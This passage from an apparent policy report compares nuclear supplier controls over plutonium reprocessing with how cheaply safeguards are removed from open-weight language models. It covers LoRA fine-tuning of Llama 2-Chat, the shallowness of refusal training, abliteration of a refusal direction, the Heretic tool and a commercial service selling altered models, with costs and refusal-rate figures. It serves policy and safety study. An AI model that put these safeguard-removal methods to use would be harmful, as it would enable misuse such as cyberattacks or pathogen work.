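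By November Habib and Lord were considering whether to increase the pressure, propose a moratorium on construction, or accept the plant and try to limit the risk. Increasing the pressure was workable because other suppliers cooperated. According to Geopolitical Monitor's *The Secret History of South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, France supported the American policy but would not initiate the cancellation of the sale. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, attached conditions to its contract at Kissinger's request. South Korea gave up the French plant in January 1976. The threat to the loan would have been much less effective if Canada or France had been willing to take over as South Korea's preferred supplier, as the Soviet Union did for India when Canada cut it off.

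France's sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan took longer to stop. France abandoned it in 1978, and Gilinsky and colleagues count this among the important American successes of the period. But Pakistan still had a path to a bomb through enrichment. While suppliers concentrated on plutonium, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan was giving his country plans for enrichment centrifuges and lists of contractors that he had stolen from Urenco, a European enrichment company where he worked. Suppliers had worried less about enrichment because they believed the technology was still tightly held.

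After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States also ignored Pakistan's nuclear activities because it wanted Pakistani help. Gilinsky and colleagues reported in 2004 that Pakistan might be trying to revive the reprocessing plant, possibly with Chinese assistance.

### Long-term consent for Japan, and South Korea's wait

The United States had a consent right over Japan's reprocessing and mostly gave its consent. In August 1978 American officials told Congress that Japan wanted to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing. This was the first subsequent arrangement that the United States approved under the new law, and similar ones followed until 1988. President Jimmy Carter had at first taken a hard line on reprocessing. Gilinsky and colleagues recount that he quickly reversed himself over Japan after his adviser Gerard Smith reminded him that the Second World War had started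 after the United States cut off Japan's oil supply.

In 1988, the United States and Japan replaced repeated requests with a standing permission. Their revised agreement came with 30 years of advance consent for Japan to send spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing. The US Department of Energy also gave 30-year consent for ships to bring the separated plutonium back. The arrangement was controversial, but Congress did not block it. Japan could now plan decades ahead, but the United States gave up the opportunity to reconsider each shipment, which is the main practical use of a consent right.

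South Korea is still seeking wider permission to reprocess. It cannot reprocess fuel covered by its agreement with the United States without American consent. The agreement runs until November 2035 and then renews automatically every five years. A joint statement of November 2025 appeared to make wider permission more likely. It combined $350 billion of South Korean investment with tariff concessions, support for nuclear-powered submarines, and a path towards civil enrichment and reprocessing (Ji 2026, *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*).

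Formal negotiations began in Seoul on 2 June 2026. The two sides had planned a second round for July but had not set a date by 1 October, according to The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026). At the end of October, an American official told reporters in Seoul that the two countries had room to cooperate on reprocessing but still had many issues to work through.

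Ji reported on 8 November that the talks had effectively stalled since the June meeting. Although the commitments in the statement are not legally conditional on one another, South Korea's presidential National Security Office acknowledged that delays to the investment projects had held up the security discussions. The two countries' foreign ministers met in Paris two days later. The Korea Times reported in *S. Korea, US top diplomats discuss N. Korea, bilateral issues in Paris* (2026) that the talks had still made no substantial progress on the reprocessing commitment.

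American politics may slow things further, because the Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and a revised 123 agreement would have to go before Congress for review. But the United States also has some reason to cooperate, since it wants to quadruple its nuclear power capacity by 2050. The official who briefed reporters in October said it needed experienced Korean companies to help, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. South Korea still has to ask for American permission, but its bargaining position is a good deal stronger than in 1975, when it needed an American loan to build a reactor.

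### Is reprocessing a narrow step?

Reprocessing only partly meets the test on legitimate uses, because it has enough civilian users to make an outright ban difficult. President Gerald Ford said in 1976 that reprocessing should go ahead only if the world could overcome the proliferation risks. In April 1977, President Jimmy Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States, hoping, according to PBS, that other countries would follow. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing and the Problems of Safeguarding Against the Spread* (1980) records the American argument that the country could keep its nuclear power programme going without reprocessing. Japan, which had less domestic energy, continued to reprocess fuel.

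Gilinsky and colleagues call commercial reprocessing highly uneconomic, but Taebi and Kadak judge the closed fuel cycle to be the more economical one. For control, though, the size of the operation probably matters more than its profitability. Civil reprocessing takes place in large plants that serve whole national power programmes, so a supplier can examine each request separately, as American officials did with Japan for ten years.

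Reprocessing is the only way to get plutonium out of spent fuel, but a state can also build a bomb by enriching uranium, and centrifuges have made that easier to do on a small scale and easier to hide. Pakistan's case shows that restricting reprocessing achieves less when enrichment is still possible.

Reprocessing knowledge was less scarce than the suppliers would have liked, because much of it was public before they tried to restrict it. The United States disclosed extensive information on reprocessing at the 1955 Geneva conference and then trained foreign specialists, including Indians and Pakistanis, in its national laboratories. Information remained openly available after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. GAO reported in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1987) that the energy department had produced 258 documents on reprocessing in 1984 and 1985 that anyone could obtain, and that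 countries posing a proliferation risk had obtained them.

North Korea showed that a determined government does not need to buy a plant when it reprocessed spent fuel from its own plutonium-production reactor. Gilinsky and colleagues infer that reprocessing is "not particularly difficult" for a country with modest technical abilities, though they concede that fuel from ordinary power reactors is harder to reprocess than North Korea's. Reprocessing therefore only partly meets the test of scarcity, because an individual or small group has almost no prospect of doing it, but a state that can run power reactors probably has, or could acquire, most of what it needs.

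A dispute over how quickly such a state could act, and whether anyone would notice, began at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government laboratory with long experience of reprocessing. In a memorandum of 30 August 1977, specialists there presented a conceptual design for a small, simple reprocessing plant. They estimated that a country could have one running in four to six months, and they thought it would be easy to hide.

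Opponents of the Ford and Carter policy used the memorandum to argue that banning commercial reprocessing plants did nothing for security if any country with power reactors could extract plutonium in a hidden plant. But the same reasoning suggested that the reactors themselves were too dangerous to sell, so the nuclear industry was reluctant to support it. Supporters of the policy tended to dismiss the memorandum because their concern was large commercial plants.

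*Quick and Secret Construction of Plutonium Reprocessing Plants* (GAO, 1978) examined the claim that a country could secretly build a reprocessing plant in four to six months, and found that experts disagreed widely about how long it would take. GAO judged four to six months "not highly probable" but credible in some circumstances. It added that, without a deadline, many countries without nuclear weapons had or could acquire the technical ability to build such a plant. For comparison, India openly built its Trombay plant in about three years and intended to use it for decades.

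Government agencies told GAO that a country building a secret reprocessing plant would run a substantial risk of detection. GAO reported this cautiously, because it had seen only some of the relevant information and recognized that detection had limits. It also concluded that the possibility of secret plants should not weigh heavily in decisions about commercial reprocessing, since American policy was mainly concerned with the spread of legitimate plants. This is a reasonable but partial answer. A declared plant gives a government trained staff, working equipment and a stock of separated plutonium, so restricting declared plants is worthwhile even if a few states could separate plutonium without one.

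Gilinsky and colleagues returned to the memorandum in 2004. They thought it might have overstated how easily a country could work quickly and in secret, but that it and later studies had made an important point about the danger of power reactors. They believed a hidden plant could probably stay hidden until its operators removed spent fuel from a reactor and began to process it. Inspectors might detect the work at that point, but the operators could produce enough plutonium for weapons before other governments reacted. Sokolski's preface adds that inspectors learned of laboratory quantities of weapons material made in South Korea and Taiwan only years afterwards. Those were small amounts, and nobody can hide a commercial plant in the same way.

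Supplier control is most effective at refusing permission to reprocess, and it works for supplied reactors and fuel. Suppliers stopped two plants in the 1970s, and American law has given the United States a continuing say over fuel it exported decades ago. Reversal is less certain because a supplier with the right to demand plutonium back still depends on the customer to hand it over. Refusal also works only while the customer wants something that the supplier can withhold and nobody else will provide. North Korea was reprocessing fuel from its own reactor, so it needed no supplier's consent.

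## Llama 2-Chat in 2023: what safeguard removal cost and why it was cheap

Meta gave up its leverage as a supplier in July 2023, when it released the weights of its Llama 2 models for download. It published models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, each in a plain pretrained version and a "Chat" version with refusal training. In the model card in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta promised new Chat versions as it improved their safety. By October, three groups of researchers had removed most of the refusals from Chat models for very little money.

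### Three experiments

Llama 2 70B was the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, removed the refusals from its Chat version with less than $200 and one GPU, the kind of chip used to train most AI models. The money went to renting the chip and producing synthetic training examples. They kept the cost down with a standard technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Out of 783 harmful requests, the original model refused 744 and the altered one refused 5. The altered model also refused some of another 103 requests about copyright, which the training examples had not covered, but its refusal rate over the whole set was still only 1.9 percent.

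The altered model was about as capable as before. Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, went from 0.62 to 0.63, and its score on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, went from 0.82 to 0.83. Lermen and his co-authors did not release the altered weights, the training examples or the exact method.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used smaller models but more of them, eight from five organisations. Removing the safeguards took 100 examples and no more than an hour of GPU time. The original models gave harmful answers to between 0 and 25.5 percent of 200 test requests, and the altered ones to at least 98 percent. Average scores on six tests of general ability barely changed, going from 47.2 to 47.3 for the 7-billion-weight Llama model and from 55.8 to 55.1 for the 13-billion-weight model, though the larger model lost 2.5 points in mathematics.

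Qi, Zeng and colleagues used the smallest set of examples, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Ten harmful examples and five updates to the weights were enough to make the 7-billion-weight Llama model answer half of their 330 test requests harmfully. They also attacked a hosted model through its developer's fine-tuning service.

| Experiment | Llama 2-Chat model | Examples | Cost | Before | After |
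|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 70 billion weights | Not published | Under $200, one GPU | Refused 95% | Refused 0.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | 7 billion | 100 | Within one GPU-hour | 0% harmful | 98.5% harmful |
| Yang and colleagues | 13 billion | 100 | Within one GPU-hour | 0% harmful | 99.5% harmful |
| Qi and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | 5 weight updates | 0.3% harmful | 50.0% harmful |
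| Qi and colleagues | 7 billion | 100 | About 50 weight updates | 0.3% harmful | 80.0% harmful |

The percentages in the last column aren't directly comparable. Lermen's group counted refusals, and Yang's group counted answers that broke the safety rules. Qi's group had another AI model, GPT-4, grade each reply from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s, so vague or half-useful answers were left out. That probably explains part of the gap between 80 and 98.5 percent on the same 7-billion-weight model.

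None of these figures shows that the answers would have helped anyone do serious harm. Two people rated the altered 13-billion-weight model's replies for Yang's group and put 76 percent in the most harmful category, but they judged only the text and did not test whether the advice worked. Lermen's group accepted that the models of 2023 could be misused only to a limited extent. They were more worried that developers would release much more capable models with refusals that were just as easy to remove.

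Meta had also published pretrained versions of Llama 2 that never had refusals to remove. But Yang and colleagues argue that the Chat version is more useful to someone with bad intentions, because a plain pretrained model is poor at following instructions in a conversation. Rewording requests was also an option, but it worked less well than fine-tuning. With a simple prompting trick, the unaltered Llama 2-Chat models still refused between 35 and 55 percent of a second set of 520 harmful requests, while the fine-tuned 7- and 70-billion-weight models refused none. That reliability matters to someone who wants to ask a long series of questions.

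### Why a hundred examples were enough

A hundred examples cannot teach a model much. If Llama 2-Chat had lacked the dangerous knowledge, an hour of training could not have supplied it, but the experiments contain several signs that the model already had it.

Yang and colleagues left three categories of request out of the training examples, and the altered models still answered requests in those categories. The examples were also entirely in English, yet the altered 13-billion-weight Llama model gave harmful answers to 98.5 percent of the same requests in Chinese and 92.5 percent in French. A hundred English examples could not have taught the model those languages. Its ability in the languages and subjects was already there, and the fine-tuning had made it more likely to answer harmful requests in general. A policy brief on the Qi experiments, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing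 Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), draws the same conclusion.

The effect also levelled off after about 100 examples. The 13-billion-weight model answered 93 percent of the test requests harmfully after training on 50 examples, 99.5 percent after 100, and all of them after 500. Someone teaching a model a new subject would expect more examples to keep helping. Meta's safety training had used about 100,000 examples, a thousand times as many as it took to undo it.

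A year later, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, worked out where in a reply the refusal training acts. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on all the text before it. Llama 2-Chat began 96.1 percent of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers suspected that the model's refusals depended mostly on these openings.

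To check, the researchers took the plain pretrained version of the 7-billion-weight model, which had no refusal training and gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of test requests. When they made each of its replies begin with an apology and a refusal, the harmful share fell to 2.1 percent, because the model had learned in pretraining that text starting with a refusal normally continues as one. When they instead started the Chat model off with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful text more than half the time.

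They also compared the two versions token by token using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, which is zero when the sets are identical. On harmful answers, the Chat model's predictions differed a good deal from the pretrained model's over the first few tokens but were close to them after that. Refusal training had therefore mainly changed how a reply begins.

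Fine-tuning removes safeguards quickly because it changes the model most where its predictions are furthest from the example answer. For each token in that answer, the training algorithm computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. For example, if a Chat model gives the first word of a helpful answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty is about 6.9. If it gives a later word a probability of 1 in 2, the penalty is about 0.7. The corrections therefore go mostly to the opening, where the refusals are. In the 2024 experiment, the share of harmful answers from Llama 2-Chat rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two updates to the weights, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

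Refusal training probably ends up shallow because it doesn't train the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer and then refuse. When developers instead let the model generate replies and reward the good ones, the model soon opens every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, so it never produces the harmful continuations that training would discourage.

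Qi and colleagues measured this on only two small models, Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, but more recent work is consistent with their findings. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that in five models, harmful fine-tuning cut the probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. Safety training can also be made less shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed how a model progresses through its safety training, which made the suppression of unsafe text about three times as strong in total and extended it well into the reply. That should help against users who can only control how a reply starts. Someone who holds the weights can keep training until the deeper suppression is gone too, although it may take more effort.

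### One part in two million

The imbalance between building Llama 2 and altering it is easy to estimate. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives a rule of thumb of about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text. Running the model on a token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working backwards through the network to find out how each weight should change takes about twice as much again, which makes six. For the 70-billion-weight model, with its 2 trillion tokens of pretraining text:

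- Pretraining: 6 × 70 billion weights × 2 trillion tokens = 8.4 × 10²³ operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × 70 billion weights × 1 million tokens = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations
- Fine-tuning ÷ pretraining = 1 part in 2 million

The figure of one million tokens is an assumption, because Lermen's group did not publish its training examples. It seems high for an experiment like Yang's. Yang's question-and-answer pairs average about 180 words, so a hundred of them come to perhaps 24,000 tokens, and a million tokens would cover the set about forty times. The ratio depends only on the amount of text, because the number of weights cancels out. Ten times as much text would still make the ratio only one part in 200,000.

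Reported training times support the estimate. According to *Collaborative Hardware and Software Design in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), pretraining the 70-billion-weight model took over 1,720,000 GPU-hours. One two-millionth of that is about 52 minutes. *Badllama 3* (2024) describes removing refusals from Llama 3 70B, a later model of the same size, in 45 minutes on one GPU, for less than $2.50. The two models and training methods differ, so the close match is partly luck, but the order of magnitude seems right.

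The gap in money is smaller but still enormous. At the price implied by *Badllama 3*, a little over $3 an hour, renting the chips to pretrain Llama 2 70B would have cost between $5 million and $6 million. The $200 that Lermen's group budgeted is roughly 1/30,000 of that. The gap is smaller in money because some of the $200 went on producing examples, and any small job has overheads that a count of operations leaves out. The $2.50 for Llama 3 covers only the chip, so it doesn't show that the full price fell eightyfold in a year.

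India's bomb was also cheap relative to the spending that preceded it, but not nearly as cheap as removing Llama 2-Chat's safeguards. A 1972 American estimate put the yearly cost of a few bombs at about 1 to 2 percent of what India had already spent on its civil nuclear programme. That yearly cost excludes the reprocessing plant.

The work also needs doing only once. Because LoRA leaves the original weights alone and puts the changes in a small add-on, the person who made the change can pass on the add-on by itself. *Badllama 3* puts its size at under 100 megabytes, and anyone with a copy of the same Llama model can attach it. The second user needs no examples, training time or skill in fine-tuning. A state that has learned to reprocess still needs a shielded plant for every tonne of fuel. (Editing out refusals directly, without any training, later made even the first user's work lighter.)

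### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals too

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on ordinary collections of instructions and answers that many developers use to make models more helpful. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent with Alpaca, from 0.6 to 12.1 percent with Dolly, and from 0 to 18.8 percent with LLaVA-Instruct, which is used to train models to discuss images. These increases were much smaller than those from deliberate removal. The researchers suggest that the model may partly forget its earlier training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

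Newer models have the same weakness, though not uniformly. In November 2026, Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, fine-tuned two small models, each with about 3 billion weights:

| Model | Training material | Harmful requests refused afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.0%, down from 95.5% |
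| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GSM8K | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Alpaca (general instructions) | 49.6% |

Training on the same mathematics problems weakened one model's refusals but left the other, a Llama model, refusing nearly everything. Different training material, used with the same procedure, removed about half of the Llama model's refusals. A developer can't tell from the subject matter alone how much fine-tuning will weaken a model's refusals, and would have to test each model afterwards.

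The Qwen result is also less alarming when refusals of harmless requests are taken into account. The original model wrongly refused 19.8 percent of them, which fell to 7.3 percent after the mathematics training. Much of the change was therefore a general drop in refusals, and the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones declined only slightly. Its mathematics improved by about 10 points, which was the purpose of the training. Most honest users would probably consider that a good trade, though they might not notice it.

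All this makes it difficult to write a rule against safeguard removal. A rule against any fine-tuning that leaves a model refusing much less than before would catch a company that had taught a model school mathematics. A higher threshold would spare most accidents, but perhaps not all. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused only about half of harmful requests after the Alpaca training, and Llama 2-Chat 7B answered half of its test requests harmfully after training on ten deliberately harmful examples. The two experiments used different models, requests and measures, so the figures can't be equated. Still, an inspector with only the finished model might struggle to tell whether its safeguards had been removed by accident.

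Looking at the training examples would help more, because a set of harmful questions with full answers has few innocent explanations. But it wouldn't settle every case. Qi and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an attacker who knew about the accidental damage could search for innocent-looking examples that cause the most damage. And when people fine-tune an open-weight model on their own machines, nobody else sees the examples.

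Legitimate use poses a bigger problem with safeguard removal than with reprocessing. A power company does not separate plutonium by accident while generating electricity, but some unknown fraction of routine fine-tuning removes refusals as a side effect. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues from the deliberate attacks that a safety evaluation of a released model does not carry over to the versions other people make from it. The same argument applies when people remove the refusals by accident.

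Honest users can limit the damage. Heimann and Jacob gave the short final answers in the mathematics problems more influence on the training and the long worked solutions less. Qwen then refused 85.7 percent of harmful requests instead of 81.0, and its mathematics score was almost the same. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism near the model's output that triggers a refusal, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose but possible to recover. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes repairing the model by copying the original's refusal signal back into the fine-tuned weights. A company that sells a customised model could reasonably be expected to test for lost refusals and restore them, but someone who removed them on purpose has no reason to.

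## Abliteration and the 2026 trade in models that do not refuse

Fine-tuning needs training examples and at least a short training run. In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a way to remove refusals without further training or any examples of harmful answers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, they traced refusals in each of 13 chat models to a single internal signal, then edited the weights so that the models could no longer produce it. People now call this method abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". By September 2026, free software had automated it, users had posted thousands of altered models online, and a company in California was selling access to one.

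### The refusal direction

While a language model reads a request, it keeps a list of thousands of numbers for each token, and each layer of the network adjusts that list. The list gives a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, just as two numbers give a point on a map. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of the numbers. Earlier researchers had found directions that track the sentiment of a text, its language and whether a statement is true.

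Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks refusal, by taking the difference between its average activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. The two kinds of request differ in many ways, so this direction might have had no effect on the reply. To test that, they erased it, and models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests mostly answered them. When they added it while the models processed 100 harmless requests, the models refused those too. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. The direction was therefore both necessary for refusal and sufficient to cause it.

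Erasing the signal works because later parts of the network depend on it to start a refusal. Without it, a harmful request produces internal activity much like that of a harmless one, and the model answers helpfully, as it was trained to. Some prompting tricks may work the same way. A nonsense string that got one small model to answer harmful requests also lowered the signal to roughly its level for harmless ones, though the researchers checked only that model and string.

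The model keeps nearly all its knowledge because the edit deletes only one dimension out of thousands. On tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the largest edited model in each of five families scored within 1.5 points of the original. Scores fell by between 1 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to subjects that models refuse. Editing a 70-billion-weight model cost less than $5 in computing, compared with a budget of up to $200 for fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat in 2023.

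The first version of the technique was not very thorough on every model. Arditi and colleagues measured how often six of the models gave harmful answers to 159 test requests, with and without the default instructions that a developer places before each conversation:

| Model | Unaltered, with default instructions | Edited, with default instructions | Edited, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
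| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen Chat 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen Chat 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen Chat 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Meta's default instructions contain explicit safety rules, which the edited Llama models still largely followed. Anyone who holds the weights can leave these instructions out, but even without them, the edited 70-billion-weight Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer than two thirds of the requests. Lermen's fine-tuned version had refused fewer than one in a hundred. Although the two groups used different requests and measures, early abliteration was probably cheaper than fine-tuning and removed the safeguards less completely.

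Later research suggests that refusal is more complex than a single direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two of the findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the signal for refusing from the signal for recognising harm, so a model may still recognise a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, built around a shared core. Removing one direction left other components of refusal in place, which may be why edited models still sometimes refuse.

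Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested models on 21,600 decisions under uncertainty and found that removing refusals also changed decisions unrelated to refusing. This matters to anyone who wants to rely on an altered model's judgement, but is much less of an obstacle to someone who only wants answers.

### From a research result to a download

Abliteration spread widely once people could do it without understanding it. In 2025 the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free tool that automates it. An NPR report, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, says the process can take as little as a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests AI models for security, told NPR that the job once needed a senior data scientist and that a $400 laptop was now enough. His company sells protection against this kind of problem,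 so he has some interest in stressing how easy abliteration is.

Financial Times reporters used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to their article, which The Irish Times republished as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The altered model then answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. The Financial Times and Alice also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3, which answered a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details. These tests are good evidence that the safeguards are easy to remove, but they did not establish whether the answers would work.

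By May 2026 Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, listed more than 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that abliterated models now outnumber models on the site whose safeguards people removed by other methods. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel count hundreds of abliterated versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss alone.

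A count of listings is a rough measure. The same altered model may appear several times in different formats, and part of the tenfold rise may reflect growth in the number of models of all kinds. The count also does not measure how many people use each model.

Weidmann's own figures give some idea of the audience. He told the Financial Times that people had used Heretic to make more than 3,500 altered models, and that users had downloaded those models 13 million times:

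- 13 million downloads ÷ 3,500 models = about 3,700 downloads per model

Nobody outside the project appears to have checked these numbers. Downloads can also exceed the number of users, because one person or automated system can download a model repeatedly. A few popular models probably account for most of the total. But even if there were only one user for every hundred downloads, there would still be an average of about 37 users per altered model.

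Developers have almost no time to respond after a release. Weidmann said he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is a "known technical challenge facing all open models", and that it evaluates its own models before releasing them.

### A paid service built on GLM-5.3

The Chinese developer Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It is close to the kind of capable, easily altered model that Lermen's group had worried about in 2023. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, tested how well GLM-5.3 could turn flaws in Google Chrome into working attacks. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had thought dangerous enough to restrict to selected cyber defenders.

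Anthropic's researchers also made an abliterated copy of GLM-5.3. Its refusal rate on their harmful requests fell to 6 percent, and that of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash fell to 14 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Kumari (2026) adds in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks. Anthropic has a commercial interest in giving this warning, because it competes with Zhipu and does not publish its own weights, but independent researchers had been finding similar results for two years.

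A Palo Alto start-up called Abliteration (Abliteration.ai below, to distinguish it from the technique) was already selling the same thing. It launched an altered GLM-5.3 on 31 August 2026. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company advertised the model for "offensive cyber, red teaming, and agent testing work" that other models refuse. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The company claimed that the edit changed nothing else in the model, but Fafuła's results make that doubtful.

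An Abliteration.ai spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. But TechCrunch found in September that the service would write code to steal saved passwords and would help with growing a dangerous pathogen (cited in Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*).

On 23 October the company added a cheaper model built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another Chinese open-weight model, and advertised that it keeps no record of inputs or outputs. That week website owners were rushing to fix two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites. Wright thought the timing was reckless but reports no attack traced to the new model.

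### What is known about use and harm

Researchers have measured how altered models reply, but not how much harm people do with them. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) reports a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation he directs, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Two of the models were altered ones that anyone could download, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57 percent of responses were full refusals. Two models are a small sample, but the figures agree with Anthropic's.

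Hadley's team also compared the answers with what a competent person could find through web searches. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available. This counts against Weidmann's argument that a model is much like a search engine. But only two of the 27 were altered, so at least 13 of those 15 models gave such answers with their safeguards still in place.

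The evidence of misuse is anecdotal, and none of it establishes that an altered model contributed to a crime. The Counter Extremism Project reported that a participant in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls was told to try Heretic. Several people on X said they had made pornography with abliterated models.

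Hadley also cites his organisation's tracker, which records more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths. He does not say that any of them involved an altered model. Some attackers have planned violence with ordinary chatbots, so the tracker can't be used to measure how much difference removing safeguards makes.

Better evidence will be hard to get, because OpenAI monitors ChatGPT but nobody monitors a model on a private computer, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) points out. Misuse is therefore reported only if someone boasts about it or investigators find the model afterwards. The small number of known cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare, but it doesn't show that misuse is common either.

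Abliterated models may do harm by encouraging users, even without giving them instructions. Samuel Hunter, NCITE's director of academic research, told NPR that some of these models cheerfully praise a user's plan to build a bomb, and he worries about the effect on an isolated person. The risk is plausible, but no study has yet measured it in altered models.

### The dispute over legitimate use

Security testing is the best-supported reason for wanting a model that doesn't refuse. Defenders need to reproduce an attack to check whether their systems can withstand it, and a commercial model may refuse to help because their requests look like an attacker's. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it turned down harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. A co-founder of Abliteration.ai told TechCrunch that the company wants defenders to "move as fast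 as possible" by modelling bad actors, according to a summary in SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Some security firms find these models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing ones.

Altered models have other legitimate users. Schwartz, who warns about the spread of these models, accepts that they can help catch criminals, and Hunter says police may use one to simulate terrorist attacks.

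Weidmann objects mainly on political grounds, arguing that a "very small set of entities" decides what AI models may say, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power for good. Some refusals do have little to do with safety. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) describes editing two Chinese models so that they answer fully on censored topics while still refusing harmful requests. If this vendor's account of its own product is accurate, someone can remove the censorship and keep the safety refusals. A ban on every edit that removes refusals would then also stop people from undoing censorship.

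The critics focus on who else gets access. In TechCrunch's report, Andrew Yoon, an AI safety specialist, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm. SC Media's summary says Abliteration.ai had not yet set up robust identity checks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies could sell dangerous capabilities "without any regulation". Gizmodo notes that no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and that the government's voluntary pre-release checks exempt open-source models.

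The need for security testing justifies giving such models to defenders, but not giving them to anyone who pays. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview was one attempt to limit access to defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, say that the selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders. Weidmann could fairly reply that this approach lets a single company choose who counts as a defender. His objection is strongest where a model refuses to discuss a political or historical subject, and much weaker where it refuses to help someone grow a pathogen.

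### What a rule on fine-tuning would miss

A rule that applied only to fine-tuning would not cover abliteration, which involves no training. An inspector looking for harmful questions paired with answers would find none. A threshold based on computing power would not help either, because the edit requires so little computation.

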